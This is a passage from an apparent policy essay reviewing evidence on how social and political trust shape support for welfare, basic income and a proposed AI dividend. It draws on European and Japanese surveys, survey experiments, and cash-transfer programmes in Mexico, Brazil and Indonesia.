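To test whether trust was the cause, Daniele and Geys looked at the children of immigrants, who inherit some of their trust from parents raised under another country's welfare system. They conclude that trust leads people to support the welfare state. But these children, like the descendants of emigrants to America, may inherit views on redistribution along with trust. In 2011 Luttmer and the economist Monica Singhal found that immigrants' views on redistribution resemble those common in the countries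 they left, and that the resemblance persists in the second generation.

The effect of trust in others also depended on how good people thought their country's institutions were. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, describe a related finding by the sociologist Stefan Svallfors from the same round of the survey. He found that how strongly people's wish for equality was linked to support for higher taxes and spending depended on whether they thought the government was efficient.

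Pitlik and Kouba studied support for state intervention in general, not only benefits. Using surveys from 37 rich and European countries between 1990 and 2008, they measured whether people wanted the state to own more businesses, take more responsibility for people's living and be warier of competition. Earlier research had argued that distrustful people want more state control because they fear what businesses will do without it. Pitlik and Kouba found that the effect of trust in strangers depends on how much confidence people have in the state and in large companies. This matters for AI wealth because voters who distrust Congress may distrust OpenAI even more.

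### Cheating and suspicion of cheating

Algan and colleagues' model predicts that uncivic people want more redistribution than civic people, and that everyone wants less of it when they think others cheat.

To test the first prediction, Algan and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks whether it is ever justifiable to claim benefits without being entitled to them, dodge fares, cheat on taxes, accept bribes, drop litter or buy stolen goods. They counted people as civic on a question if they answered "never", as around 60% to 70% did on each. As predicted, civic people were less keen on making incomes more equal. Those who said false benefit claims are never justifiable scored 0.16 points lower on a ten-point scale of support for more equal incomes, slightly more than the difference between people one step apart on the left-right scale.

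This support is weaker than it looks. The gap was largest for littering, at 0.29 points, and smallest for cheating on taxes, at 0.07. Algan and colleagues take the littering result as a sign that the questions capture honesty in general and not just opinions about the poor. But in their model, uncivic people want a large welfare state partly because they dodge the taxes that pay for it, so tax cheating should matter a lot. The question about equal incomes also doesn't mention taxes or benefits.

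The evidence for the second prediction is better. In the 2008-09 European Social Survey, people in 24 countries used a scale from 0 to 10 to say whether the government should cut taxes and social spending or raise both. The table uses estimates from Algan and colleagues to compare people whose answers to each question were at opposite extremes.

| Question | Extra support among people who gave the most trusting answer |
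|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | 0.7 points |
| Do most people try to be fair? | 0.5 points |
| Do people mostly try to be helpful? | 0.5 points |
| Do many people get benefits they aren't entitled to? | 0.8 points |
| Do most unemployed people not really try to find a job? | 0.9 points |
| Do employees often pretend to be sick? | 0.7 points |
| For comparison: far left against far right | 1.2 points |

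Suspicion of benefit cheats separates people nearly as much as ideology does, but only at the extremes. Suppose trust caused the whole difference, and one American in eight had moved from complete trust to complete distrust, which is roughly the size of the fall in trust since 1972. Average support for taxes and spending would then drop by less than 0.1 points out of ten. A drop that small might decide a close election, but it wouldn't be enough to end a welfare state.

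Algan and colleagues warn against reading these results as cause and effect. Someone who dislikes paying tax may have come to believe that claimants are frauds to justify that dislike.

### European support for basic income

The 2016-17 round of the European Social Survey was the first academic survey to ask about basic income across many countries. It described basic income as a monthly government payment to everyone, working or not, that covers essential living costs. The scheme "replaces many other social benefits", is funded by taxes, and lets people keep their other income.

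*The Past, Present and Future of European Welfare Attitudes* (Meuleman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) reports that support for a basic income ranged from 33.9% in Norway to 80.4% in Lithuania. Support was also low in Sweden and Switzerland. It was above 60% in Russia, Hungary, Israel, Slovenia and Portugal, according to the European Social Survey's *Europeans receptive to new welfare policy ideas*. Norwegians and Swedes are among the most trusting people in the world, so if trust in strangers were the main source of support, the ranking should be roughly reversed.

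The phrase about replacing other benefits probably explains much of this. A Norwegian who says yes would give up some of the best social insurance in Europe, while a Lithuanian would give up much less. Meuleman and colleagues found more support in countries with more unequal incomes. They think people welcome basic income as an improvement on weak benefits and see less need for it where benefits work well. Parolin and Siöland (2019), in *Support for a Universal Basic Income*, suggest there may be a "demand-capacity paradox", in which people most want a basic income where the state is least able to provide one.

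Distrust itself could also raise support, if people who expect officials to run services badly would rather have cash. These explanations are very hard to separate with 23 countries, because poverty, weak benefits and low trust tend to occur together.

The ranking of countries by support for basic income may not be stable. In a poll of 14 EU countries for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, reported by Citizen's Income Trust, support was highest in Germany, at 62%, and lowest in Portugal, at 35%. In the European Social Survey, Portugal was among the most supportive countries and only 45% of Germans were in favour. YouGov's *Support for a basic income is varied* also puts Germany first among seven countries, at 55%, and finds that people in most of them doubt their government could afford it. These polls used different wording at different times, but opinions that vary this much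 are probably not very firm.

Support for a basic income can be lower in a vote than in a survey. In a June 2016 referendum, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. When the European Social Survey interviewed Swiss people within about a year of the vote, at least a third said they were in favour.

A summary by the European Social Survey (2023) compares support for basic income with support for two other reforms, means-testing benefits and helping unemployed people back to work. About half of respondents favoured basic income, but it was the most popular of the three only in Lithuania, Russia, Hungary and Slovenia. Help with finding work came first in most countries.

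### How much trust matters for basic income

Gubello used the same survey to test the prediction that political mistrust lowers support for a basic income while generalised mistrust doesn't. The test covered 265 regions in 21 countries and compared people only with others in their own region, so the gap between Norway and Lithuania doesn't affect the results. Gubello measured political mistrust by combining answers about parliament, politicians and parties, and generalised mistrust by combining answers on whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful.

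People whose political mistrust was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) were 4.8% of a standard deviation less supportive of basic income, a very small difference. If everyone in an evenly split country became that much more mistrustful, support would fall from 50% to about 48%. Being two income groups higher, out of ten, was associated with a drop of about the same size.

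Generalised mistrust had an estimated effect of a 0.6% of a standard deviation fall, which Gubello couldn't distinguish from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of 1.6%, which rules out an effect as large as that of political mistrust, but not a smaller one.

Gubello then compared basic income with three other policies. The table shows how much lower support for each policy was, as a percentage of a standard deviation, when mistrust was one standard deviation higher. All figures are adjusted for income, education, political views and other personal characteristics.

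| Policy | Political mistrust | Generalised mistrust |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income that replaces other benefits | 5.5 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Training for unemployed people, paid for by lower unemployment benefit | 3.7 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Extra benefits for working parents, paid for by much higher taxes | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Higher taxes on fossil fuels | 14.6 | 4.2 |

Generalised mistrust seems to matter when taxes rise and not when the money comes from other benefits, as the model predicts. But the gap between basic income and parental benefits, 1.7 points, is well within the margin of error. The gap for fossil fuel taxes is clearer, though opinions on those taxes also depend on cars and climate change. Political mistrust was a stronger predictor of opinions than generalised mistrust for all four policies.

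Support for basic income was 8% of a standard deviation lower among respondents who agreed both that many people get benefits they aren't entitled to and that most unemployed people don't really look for work. In the model, this suspicion shouldn't matter. These respondents may object to paying people who don't work, even when the payment is legal. A universal payment removes the opportunity for benefit fraud but doesn't answer that objection. The objection should be weaker for an AI dividend of $1,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

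Fear of waste seems to partly explain the link between political mistrust and lower support. Among people who thought that benefits strain the economy too much, support was lower by 7.8% of a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of political mistrust, compared with 3.0% among everyone else.

The question's wording makes these results harder to interpret. Gubello reads it as a choice between basic income and other public spending. But respondents were told only that taxes would pay for the scheme, not whether taxes would rise, so some may have pictured a tax increase. The question also combines several ideas that people judge separately. Gielens (2023), in *Dimensions of controversy*, found that the Dutch hold distinct opinions about paying everyone, redistributing income and attaching no conditions. An AI dividend on the Sanders model would go to everyone, like the scheme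 in the survey, but it would not cover living costs or draw on ordinary people's taxes, and it need not replace any benefits.

### Conditions, recipients and who pays

*Between ideology and self-interest* (Busemeyer and Rinscheid, 2025) tested how much support for a scheme depends on its details. In August 2022, 4,500 people in Germany each saw three schemes chosen at random from 576 possible combinations of amount, recipients, residence rules, conditions and funding. Predicted support ranged from 26% for the least popular combination to 61% for the most popular. That 35-point range is far larger than any difference Gubello found for trust.

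Support depended heavily on how the payment was funded. Taxing the rich was by far the most popular source, and raising value-added tax, which everyone pays, was the least popular. This is encouraging for a levy on AI companies, although people may think differently about companies that employ them or hold their pensions. Support rose with the monthly amount up to €1,200 but not beyond. Germans supported a payment limited to citizens about as much as one that included people who had lived in the country for five years, but they liked it less if one year was enough. This fits the compromise of requiring a few years' residence.

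Schemes without conditions were the most popular, which surprised Busemeyer and Rinscheid. Similar studies in Finland, Switzerland, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands had mostly found that people prefer recipients to do something in return, such as look for work, train or volunteer. *Who's in for no strings* likewise argues that opposition to basic income comes from its universality and lack of conditions, and that earlier research may have overestimated support for it. Busemeyer and Rinscheid suspect that Germans are an exception because of the unpopular Hartz reforms of 2005, which tied unemployment benefits to strict demands. If so, attitudes to conditions depend partly on a country's experience with them.

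Conditions on recipients could matter a lot for Amodei's income support if it covered only displaced workers. Meuleman and colleagues report that about three quarters of Europeans would cut an unemployed person's benefit for turning down a job because it paid much less than their old one. Many people who lose well-paid work to AI may face that choice.

People who support a basic income for everyone don't always want immigrants to receive it. Diermeier and Niehues, in *The difficulties of universal redistribution in times of welfare chauvinism*, found that fewer than 7% of basic income supporters in Hungary would give immigrants access to benefits even after a year in the country. Meuleman and colleagues found that only 9.7% of people across Europe would never give immigrants access, while 9.0% would give it on arrival. The largest group, 43.1%, wanted immigrants to work and pay taxes for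 at least a year first. Eastern Europeans, who are among the strongest supporters of basic income, were the most reluctant to include immigrants.

Such disagreements could block a basic income that most people like in principle. *Who wants what, and why?* (2025) uses a survey of residents of a German city before a local basic income campaign, and concludes that polarisation over the design limits the policy's prospects. Weisstanner (2022), in *COVID-19 and welfare state support*, argues that public opinion leaves parties with little electoral reason to adopt a basic income, even after the pandemic revived interest in it.

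Worry about AI might change this. Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski (2025) found in Pew survey data that Americans who were more aware of automation were more anxious about it, and that anxious people were more supportive of basic income. But Busemeyer and Rinscheid note that studies of people's actual exposure to automation have not found a strong link to support. Support may therefore depend more on how worried people are than on how much danger their jobs are in.

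### Taxes and trust in Japan

Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *The Widening Gap in Tax Attitudes*, asked people in Japan what share of their income they would be willing to pay in tax if 80% of the population earned less than a fifth of what they did and the tax went directly to poorer people. The average acceptable rate was 13.2% in 2018 and 10.2% in four surveys between 2021 and 2025. The surveys drew 18,181 responses in all.

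Average trust in the government hardly changed over this period, so a fall in trust can't explain the drop. But the rate people would accept came to depend more on their trust. In 2018, the least trusting people would accept a rate of about 11%, close to what the most trusting would accept. In the later surveys, the least trusting would accept only about 6%, while the most trusting would accept about 9% if they had middle incomes and 12% if they were in the richest fifth.

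Yamamura and Ohtake describe this as a move from unconditional generosity to generosity that depends on trust in government. They may exaggerate the change, since their baseline estimates also show a clear link between trust and the acceptable rate in 2018. They have only one survey from before the pandemic, and each survey sampled different people, so other events could explain the difference.

Trust mattered even though the question promised that the money would go straight to the poor, which should have made the government's honesty irrelevant. Distrustful people either didn't believe the promise or disliked both taxes and the government. If they didn't believe it, advocates of an AI dividend can't win over distrustful voters simply by promising that the money will arrive.

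### What these correlations leave open

All these surveys compare people who trust others with people who don't, and the two groups differ in other ways. Someone who has lost a job or fallen ill may come to distrust others and also need benefits more, which would hide some of the effect of distrust. Someone who grew up in a comfortable family may trust people and dislike taxes. Researchers can account for income and education but not for everything that has happened to a person. Gubello does not claim that the estimates on basic income are causal.

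Political trust also changes with the party in power, which makes it harder to interpret. Left-wing voters tend to favour redistribution, so surveys could link trust to support for redistribution under a left-wing government and to opposition under a right-wing one, even if nobody's views on redistribution had changed. Gubello controls for people's position on the left-right scale, but not for whether their side was governing in 2016-17.

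Asking the same questions under different governments would help. Roosma (2025), in *Welfare Attitudes in Europe*, proposed repeating the European Social Survey's welfare questions in its thirteenth round. But the survey interviews different people each time, so a repeat couldn't show whether people who lose trust also turn against redistribution.

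## Experiments and panel studies that track changes in trust

If distrust turns people against redistribution, their support for it should change when their trust does. Researchers can test this by interviewing the same people repeatedly over several years, or by changing some people's trust in a survey experiment. In an experiment, a computer randomly chooses who reads something like an article about corruption, so any later difference between readers and non-readers comes from the article or from chance. Ordinary surveys struggle to account for lifelong differences between trusting and distrustful people, but these two methods don't have to.

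Most of these studies concern political trust. Very few change what people believe about one another.

### Articles that raise or lower trust in government

In *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, Peyton (2020) tested Hetherington's argument that Americans reject redistribution because they distrust their government. In three survey experiments, Peyton used material about political corruption to produce large increases in political trust. The resulting changes in support for redistribution were small and indistinguishable from zero. They were about the same size as the estimates from two placebo experiments, where no real effect was expected.

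The randomly assigned material serves as an instrument for trust. If it raises trust by half a point and support for redistribution by 0.05 points, the estimated effect is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 points of support for each point of trust. This estimate is valid only if the material changes support through trust alone, and a story about corruption could also make readers angry or remind them of inequality. Still, that assumption is easier to believe than those behind ordinary surveys.

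For *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (2024), Devine ran four similar experiments in Britain between 2020 and 2022, with nearly 7,000 people in total, and published the plans in advance. Some respondents read a short account by an anonymous scientist who had worked with the government and found it competent and honest. Others read the same account with the praise changed to criticism. The rest read about working in a bookshop. Devine then asked everyone how often they trusted the government to do what is right, and whether it should spend more or less on pensions, the National Health Service and benefits for the unemployed.

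The accounts changed people's trust by about a third of the usual gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Those who read praise and those who read criticism ended up almost as far apart as the two parties' voters. But the effect on spending preferences was at most a tenth of the gap between those voters, and Devine could not distinguish it from zero for any of the three programmes.

According to Hetherington's theory, trust should matter most when people have to give something up, so in the last two experiments Devine asked half the respondents whether they would want more spending if it meant higher taxes. Trust made no clear difference to their answers either. In the first two experiments, some people read a version of the praise that mentioned politicians' handling of money for pensions, health and benefits, in case trust mattered only when people had spending in mind. This version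 didn't affect spending preferences, but it barely raised trust, so it was a weak test.

### Nineteen years of Swiss answers

Reading an article for two minutes may not affect people the way years of disappointment do. To look for slower effects, Devine used a Swiss survey that followed about 12,600 people between 1999 and 2018 through about 65,000 repeated interviews. Respondents rated their confidence in the federal government from 0 to 10 and said whether they wanted more or less federal social spending and higher or lower taxes on high incomes.

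Devine's model splits each person's trust into two parts:

support = β_B × (the person's average trust) + β_W × (trust this year − the person's average) + other factors

Suppose Anna's trust averages 7 and Beat's averages 4. If Anna usually wants more social spending than Beat, the difference shows up in β_B. If Beat's trust rises to 6 one year and he wants more spending that year, the change shows up in β_W. β_W is the relevant coefficient for studying the effects of falling trust.

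For social spending, β_W was tiny and indistinguishable from zero, and for taxes on high incomes it was zero. People's views of the government did change, with a typical answer about 1.3 points away from that person's own average, so a lack of change doesn't explain these results. Devine also checked whether trust in earlier years predicted later views, and found no effect or, if anything, a slightly negative one.

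Trusting people wanted more social spending than distrustful ones, but the difference between the least and most trusting was only 0.1 on a three-point scale. Even if trust caused all of it, a one-point fall in everyone's trust would reduce support by about 0.01. Trusting people were also less keen on higher taxes for high earners, a pattern that the political scientist Lucy Barnes had found across 17 countries. A levy on AI companies is closer to a tax on the rich than to a general increase in spending, so distrust of the government might slightly increase support for it.

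In one of Devine's extra checks, trust seemed to increase support for redistribution among right-wing Swiss and reduce it among left-wing Swiss. These opposite effects could cancel out in the average. Hetherington's theory predicts the increase among right-wing voters, who have to set aside their ideology to back redistribution and may do so only if they trust the government. Devine draws no firm conclusion, and the British experiments showed little sign of such differences between groups.

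If changes in trust don't change people's views on social spending, we need another explanation for why trusting people support more of it. Devine suggests that people may form both attitudes when young and then keep them. Something else stable, such as personality or moral outlook, may instead shape both. In either case, persuading a fifty-year-old to trust the government wouldn't make her want more redistribution.

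Trust might still matter when something else threatens support for redistribution. Yamamura and Ohtake, in *Preference for redistribution and institutional trust*, followed people in Japan from 2016 to 2024 and found that support for redistribution fell less after the pandemic among people who trusted the government more. This finding concerns how much trust people have when a crisis comes, whereas Devine tested what happens when their trust changes. The comparison can't rule out that trusting people's support held up better because they had an easier pandemic in other ways.

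### An experiment that did lower support

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, found that distrust reduced support for transfer programmes among Americans they had prompted to think badly of the government. They call the reduction substantial, while Devine describes it as relatively small and points out that it appeared only on questions about transfers to the poor.

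Peyton and Devine gave people something to read, while Kuziemko and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a series of negative statements about the government and showed them a graph about its lack of transparency. People who have just agreed several times that the government is bad may not want to contradict themselves by asking it to spend more. The effect Kuziemko and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the wish to be consistent, which would fade soon after the survey.

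Another possibility is that distrust reduces support only for spending on other people, as Hetherington's account would predict. Two of Devine's three questions were about pensions and the health service, which benefit nearly everyone. But Devine also found no effect on support for unemployment benefits, which most respondents don't receive.

In Kuziemko and colleagues' main experiment, Americans who saw information about inequality and taxes trusted the government less but wanted it to do more. Support for the estate tax rose by far the most. Only about one in a thousand Americans who die leave enough money to owe this tax. In a follow-up, 21% of people who received no information wanted to raise it. The share was about half among people who saw a slide that said how few families pay the tax and showed a picture of a mansion, and about a third among people who read the same fact in four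 dry sentences. Only 15% of those who received no information trusted the government, so many people who distrusted it were willing to have it tax a tiny minority more.

In their later essay *What Do Americans Think Should Be Done About Inequality?*, Kuziemko and Norton raise the possibility that inequality sustains itself by destroying the trust that redistribution needs. If so, an AI windfall that made a few people very rich could weaken support for sharing it. Their own experiment is mixed evidence for this, because the information that lowered trust also made people want a more active government.

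### Waste and the influence of the rich

"Trust in government" covers several beliefs that may have opposite effects on support for redistribution. In June 2024, Kishishita and Matsumoto tested two of them on about 2,000 people in Japan. Half guessed what share of political parties' revenue came from donations, and half guessed what share of government spending auditors and others had identified as waste. In each half, about 500 people then learned the true figure. The donations figure was meant to make people less suspicious that politicians collude with the rich, and the waste figure to make them less suspicious that the government squanders its money. Everyone then said whether they wanted to keep the income tax system, cut taxes, or raise taxes to redistribute more.

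Matsumoto and Kishishita report that increasing people's trust that the government spends efficiently had no effect on the taxes they wanted. This contradicts the researchers' model, in which people who expect less waste want higher taxes. Increasing trust that the rich have limited influence made supporters of the governing parties less in favor of progressive income tax, which the model allows for. An experiment in which people compared whole sets of policies gave the same result for this second kind of trust.

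An effect in one group of voters is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample, because testing several groups gives more chances of finding an effect by luck. The effect here may still be real, because the governing Liberal Democratic Party was then in a scandal over unreported income from fundraising parties, and its opponents had little reason to believe reassuring figures about donations.

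Kishishita and Matsumoto (2025), in *Political Trust and Preferences for Government Policies*, observe that studies rarely compare ways to expand government, such as taxing the rich, spending more on the poor or raising consumption tax. If American voters reacted like the Japanese voters in the study, reassuring them that AI companies haven't captured Congress could make them less interested in a levy.

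### Who pays

Changing who pays for a programme has a much larger effect than any of these changes in trust. *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay or the costs are hidden* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by political scientist Sam Zacher. In late 2022 and early 2023, Zacher asked 1,201 Americans to rate policies from 0 to 100, first without a cost and then paired with a tax increase.

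A majority supported public pre-kindergarten when Zacher didn't mention the cost. When the money would come from a tax rise at all income levels, support fell by nearly 30 percentage points. No policy that required such a tax rise won a majority. Several popular policies won majorities, some very large, when the money came from people earning more than $1 million a year, even though trust in the federal government was low.

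Distrust may still have had some effect. People sometimes liked a tax on the wealthy more by itself than when it paid for a particular programme. Dolan suggests that they may have doubted the government would run the programme well, although they may simply have disliked the programme itself. If distrust is the reason, it reduces support for the spending but not for the tax. An equal cash payment would avoid some of that doubt because the government would have less to run.

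Zacher tested taxes on people's incomes and capital gains, not a levy on companies. Rich respondents became much less supportive when they would have to pay, and the gap between rich and poor was especially wide among Republicans. People who expected a levy on AI companies to reduce their pensions might react the same way, though presumably less strongly.

### Beliefs about other people

The argument that redistribution needs social trust is mainly about trust in other citizens, and there is little experimental evidence on that kind of trust. In the closest test, *Trust, Information and Redistributive Attitudes in Pandemic Italy*, Colombo and Ray (2021) asked 2,690 people what share of Italians had stayed at home on Easter Monday 2020, during the first lockdown. They then told a random half the real figure. In that half, people who had guessed too low learned that other Italians were more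 cooperative than they had thought, and people who had guessed too high learned the opposite.

On a ten-point scale of how far people trusted others to follow a stay-at-home rule, the information raised scores by 1 to 1.5 points among those who had guessed too low and lowered them by 0.5 to 1.25 points among those who had guessed too high.

Colombo and Ray then asked how large Italy's minimum income benefit should be. The benefit paid a single person up to €500 a month, and respondents wanted €656 on average. The table shows how the information changed the monthly amount they preferred.

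| Group | Others cooperated more than they thought | Others cooperated less than they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about +€25 | about −€15 |
| People who thought they couldn't claim the benefit | about +€15 | about −€30 |
| People who thought they could claim it | +€30 to +€50 | +€30 to +€50 |

These changes are in the direction that the theory of free riding predicts, except among people who expected to receive the money, who wanted more of it whatever they learned about others. The changes are also small and uncertain. The €25 rise just passes a lenient statistical test, the €15 fall could easily be chance, and Colombo and Ray had not fully planned the comparison between the two kinds of people in advance. Trust moved by roughly one point in ten, which is comparable to the American decline since 1972, but the preferred benefit changed by less than 4%.

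The information had little effect on who people thought should qualify or on most of the conditions they wanted to attach. The exception was a rule requiring claimants to accept a job in another region. Support for it fell by about five percentage points among people who learned that others were more cooperative than they had thought.

In *Fraud Concerns and Support for Economic Relief Programs*, Haaland and Olden (2022) told some Norwegians that the tax authority had carried out fewer audits at the peak of the pandemic. These people became less supportive of a programme to save jobs and prevent bankruptcies. They were also more pessimistic that the authority could detect fraud, and trusted it less to handle the programme. So even in high-trust Norway, the effect came through lower confidence in a public body as well as concern about fraud.

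American evidence also links public support for aid to how strictly officials check claims. *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (Keiser, 2019) found that people who learned how burdensome the rules were for cash aid to poor families became more favourable to the programme and its recipients, though the effect varied by party. They may have felt reassured that the rules made cheating hard, or sorry for the families who had to follow them. The programme's name matters too. Moynihan's *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?* reports that even Republicans tolerate much more possible fraud in specific programmes for people they think deserving than in "welfare" in general.

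Few other experiments bear on the question. *What Shapes Perceptions of Fraud in the Social Safety Net?* (Lasky-Fink and Martinez Rodriguez, 2026) describes an American experiment that measures which recipients and programmes people suspect of cheating, and whether they support continued funding. VoxEU's *Race and redistribution in the US* describes two experiments that changed beliefs about recipients' race. White Americans supported welfare less when they believed more of its recipients were Black. This is evidence about group solidarity and need not involve any suspicion of cheating.

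None of these experiments changed people's general trust in strangers and then measured their support for a universal payment. The Italian and Norwegian results concern programmes with eligibility rules, where cheating is possible. Gubello's prediction that suspicion of cheating shouldn't reduce support for a basic income therefore still rests on survey correlations.

### How far to believe the null results

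Survey experiments usually measure an opinion minutes after changing a belief, and some effects fade quickly. Kuziemko and colleagues questioned 145 of 1,039 people again a month later. The fall in their trust had shrunk by almost half and was no longer statistically significant, but more than half of the increase in support for the estate tax remained. Short treatments can therefore have lasting effects on views about taxes, so it is less likely that Peyton and Devine found no effect simply because their treatments were short.

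Large real-world changes in trust also seem to have little effect on support for redistribution. Democrats' trust in the federal government fell sharply after the presidency changed hands in 2025. If political trust drove such support, their support should have fallen noticeably too, but there is little sign that it did. They may, however, have been thinking of what a government run by their own party would do with the money.

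Effects across generations are harder to rule out. Generational change explains part of the American decline in social trust, and Devine accepts that it could affect support for policies even if changes within one person's life don't. Neither a short experiment nor a comparison of each person with their own average would detect such an effect. But in most polls, young Americans, who are the least trusting, are more likely than their elders to say they want a larger government. If low trust is making them less generous, other influences outweigh that effect.

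People who support redistribution in a survey may also vote against it, because opponents in a real campaign would spend months telling them that officials will waste the money. None of these studies tests whether distrust also stops redistribution earlier, by making politicians expect a backlash and never propose it.

Devine asked about pensions, health care and unemployment benefits, which British people have known all their lives. Nobody has that kind of experience with a public fund of AI shares, so voters would have to rely more on what they think of the people running it. The null results therefore apply better to a cheque from the Treasury than to a fund that would pay dividends for decades.

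## Field evidence from cash transfers in low-trust places

Latin America was one of the first places to build large cash-transfer programmes, the opposite of what we would expect if people shared wealth through the state only when they trusted one another. Mexico began paying cash to poor mothers in 1997, and Brazil merged several smaller schemes into a national programme, Bolsa Família, in 2003. In surveys from 2010 to 2020, 11% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean said that most people can be trusted, compared with 41% in the OECD's other member countries (Keefer and Scartascini, 2022, *Trust*). In Brazil the share in 2020 was about 5%. Fewer than three in ten people in the region trusted their government.

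The share of Latin Americans who trusted most people fell from about 20% in 1996 to 13% in 2020, but governments still expanded these programmes. The payments didn't stop the decline, though trust might have fallen further without them.

Low trust may still have kept the programmes small. For most of its first fifteen years, Bolsa Família cost only about half a percent of GDP. Governments in the region collect about 22% of GDP in taxes, compared with 35% in the rest of the OECD. Keefer and Scartascini compared 40 countries in Latin America and the OECD and found that taxes and benefits reduced inequality more where people trusted their neighbours more. Like the other comparisons between countries, this one can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of wealth or the quality of government.

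### How Mexico and Brazil bypassed local patrons

In much of Latin America, people had good reason to distrust those who handed out benefits, because local politicians traded jobs, food or building materials for votes, a practice known as clientelism. The designers of Mexico's programme, first called Progresa, tried to stop politicians from trading its benefits in the same way. Officials used published statistics to choose poor areas, then scored each household with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates income from things an interviewer can see, such as the floor, the roof and the fridge. A federal agency kept the list of recipients, telegraph offices and banks paid the cash, and independent researchers evaluated the results.

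Brazil gave local government a larger role. Municipalities interview families and enter their details in a national register, but the federal government decides who qualifies, using a published income limit. A state bank then puts the money on a card, usually in the mother's name, so it never passes through the municipality.

Brazil's cash transfer programme seems to have weakened political patrons. In *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement*, Frey (2019) compared municipalities where the programme covered more or fewer families for reasons unrelated to local politics. Higher coverage reduced the advantage of sitting mayors, brought in better candidates and cut support for clientelistic parties. Mayors also spent more on redistribution, perhaps because they could no longer win poor people's votes with small favours.

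The rules didn't keep politics out entirely. Bauer, in *Redistributive Programs' Implementation*, used Mexico's staggered local elections to show that election timing affected how many families the programme enrolled. Safeguards also depended on the people who ran them. When the Mexican programme removed its local liaison officers, incumbents in close elections gained about 10% more votes, and when the officers returned, incumbents lost about 6%. Mayors had apparently used the officers' absence to pressure recipients.

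In Brazil, families receiving cash transfers faced penalties if they repeatedly broke the school attendance rule. Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2020), in *The political economy of program enforcement*, found that candidates allied with the president did worse in areas where more families learned of a penalty shortly before the 2008 local elections. They also found signs that enforcement was lighter before elections where an allied mayor could run again. Unconditional payments remove the reason to interfere that politicians have when officials must enforce conditions.

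Poor municipalities usually run programmes badly. *Pro‐Poor Governance* (Phillips 2026) treats Bolsa Família as an exception to a trap in which poverty weakens the state's ability to carry out policies and gives politicians little incentive to try. Bolsa Família may do better partly because the federal government pays municipalities more when they keep the register up to date and track attendance, which gives even dishonest or ungenerous mayors a reason to do the job well.

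Both programmes also outlasted the governments that created them. Progresa survived the defeat in 2000 of the party that had ruled Mexico for 71 years, and continued under two later names until President Andrés Manuel López Obrador abolished it in 2019. He put much more money into a pension for all older people, which Congress wrote into the constitution in 2020. In Brazil, some voters in the richer south saw Bolsa Família in 2006 as vote-buying paid for with their taxes. Jair Bolsonaro attacked the programme before he became president, but in office he kept it under a new name and raised the payments shortly before the 2022 election. By 2023, when President Lula had restored the old name, it cost roughly 1.5% of GDP, about three times its former share. Brazil's voters, who have almost no trust in strangers, let a large transfer programme survive and grow, partly because millions of them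 were receiving it.

### Who should draw up the list

Mexico and Brazil relied on central rules because they didn't trust local people to choose recipients. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested in Indonesia whether that distrust was justified. Pew's surveys put trust in Indonesia about level with trust in the United States, so it isn't a clear case of low trust. But its government, like those of most developing countries, can't see what poor people earn.

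Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned 640 villages to one of three ways of choosing who would get a one-off payment of about $3, roughly a day's wage. In some villages officials used a proxy means test, in others residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest, and the rest combined the two. The meetings were somewhat worse than the test at finding people who lived on less than $2 a day, but the difference was too small to change a typical programme's effect on poverty. Villagers were more satisfied with the meetings. The meetings chose different people because residents had a different idea of who counts as poor, not because the local elite had captured the process.

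The $3 payments in the first test were hardly worth fighting over, so Indonesia's government let the researchers repeat it with payments worth almost $1,000 over six years. In 2020, the government also used village meetings to distribute emergency cash during the pandemic. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, compares all three programs.

| Setting | Payment per household | Households chosen | Fall in the odds of selection when a household's spending doubles |
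|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2008–09 | $3 once | 3,900 | 59% |
| Trial in a national programme, 2010–11 | Almost $1,000 over six years | 6,320 | 68% |
| Pandemic payments, 2020 | About $150 | Over 8 million | 38% |

The last figure is lower partly because families who already received other aid, including many of the poorest, could not get this payment. When Sumarto and colleagues counted all government aid, the odds fell by 56%, close to the pilot's result. Villagers gave extra weight to widows and people who had recently been ill, and they didn't appear to discriminate against people from other provinces. In the trial with large payments, villagers were again more satisfied when they chose the recipients themselves.

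These villagers knew one another, so they were relying more on trust in particular people than on trust in strangers. A country of 342 million can't hold such a meeting. But the result suggests that people judge a list partly by whether they understand how officials made it, which counts against a secret formula even when it finds slightly more of the poor.

### What happens when the list is wrong

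In 2005 Indonesia cut its fuel subsidies and paid about a third of households roughly $100 over a year to compensate. Many payments went to the wrong families. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime*, found that crime rose and participation in community groups fell where officials had made more mistakes in choosing recipients. Because the mistakes were not randomly assigned, quarrelsome or corrupt village leadership might have caused both the mistakes and the crime. The finding is still plausible, since families in a village can see who got the money.

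Twenty years later, Indonesians are still arguing about who belongs on the recipient lists. In September 2025, Indonesian media reported that 45% of people on social assistance might be the wrong recipients (McCarthy 2026, *Who gets help and why*, Devpolicy Blog). The government began to check 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million households from its main conditional cash programme. The article also describes jealousy and protests over unfair distribution. Some of the removed families were presumably poor, because officials correct the lists using the same kind of imperfect data that was used to draw them up.

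Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, show that much of this error is unavoidable. They used household surveys to predict each family's spending from visible characteristics, 82 in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, and compared the predictions with actual spending. To reach 80% of the poor, a government would also have to pay between 22% and 31% of the people who weren't poor. Better statistics would reduce the error but not remove it, because some poor families live in solid houses and some comfortable families don't.

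### The errors of targeted and universal payments

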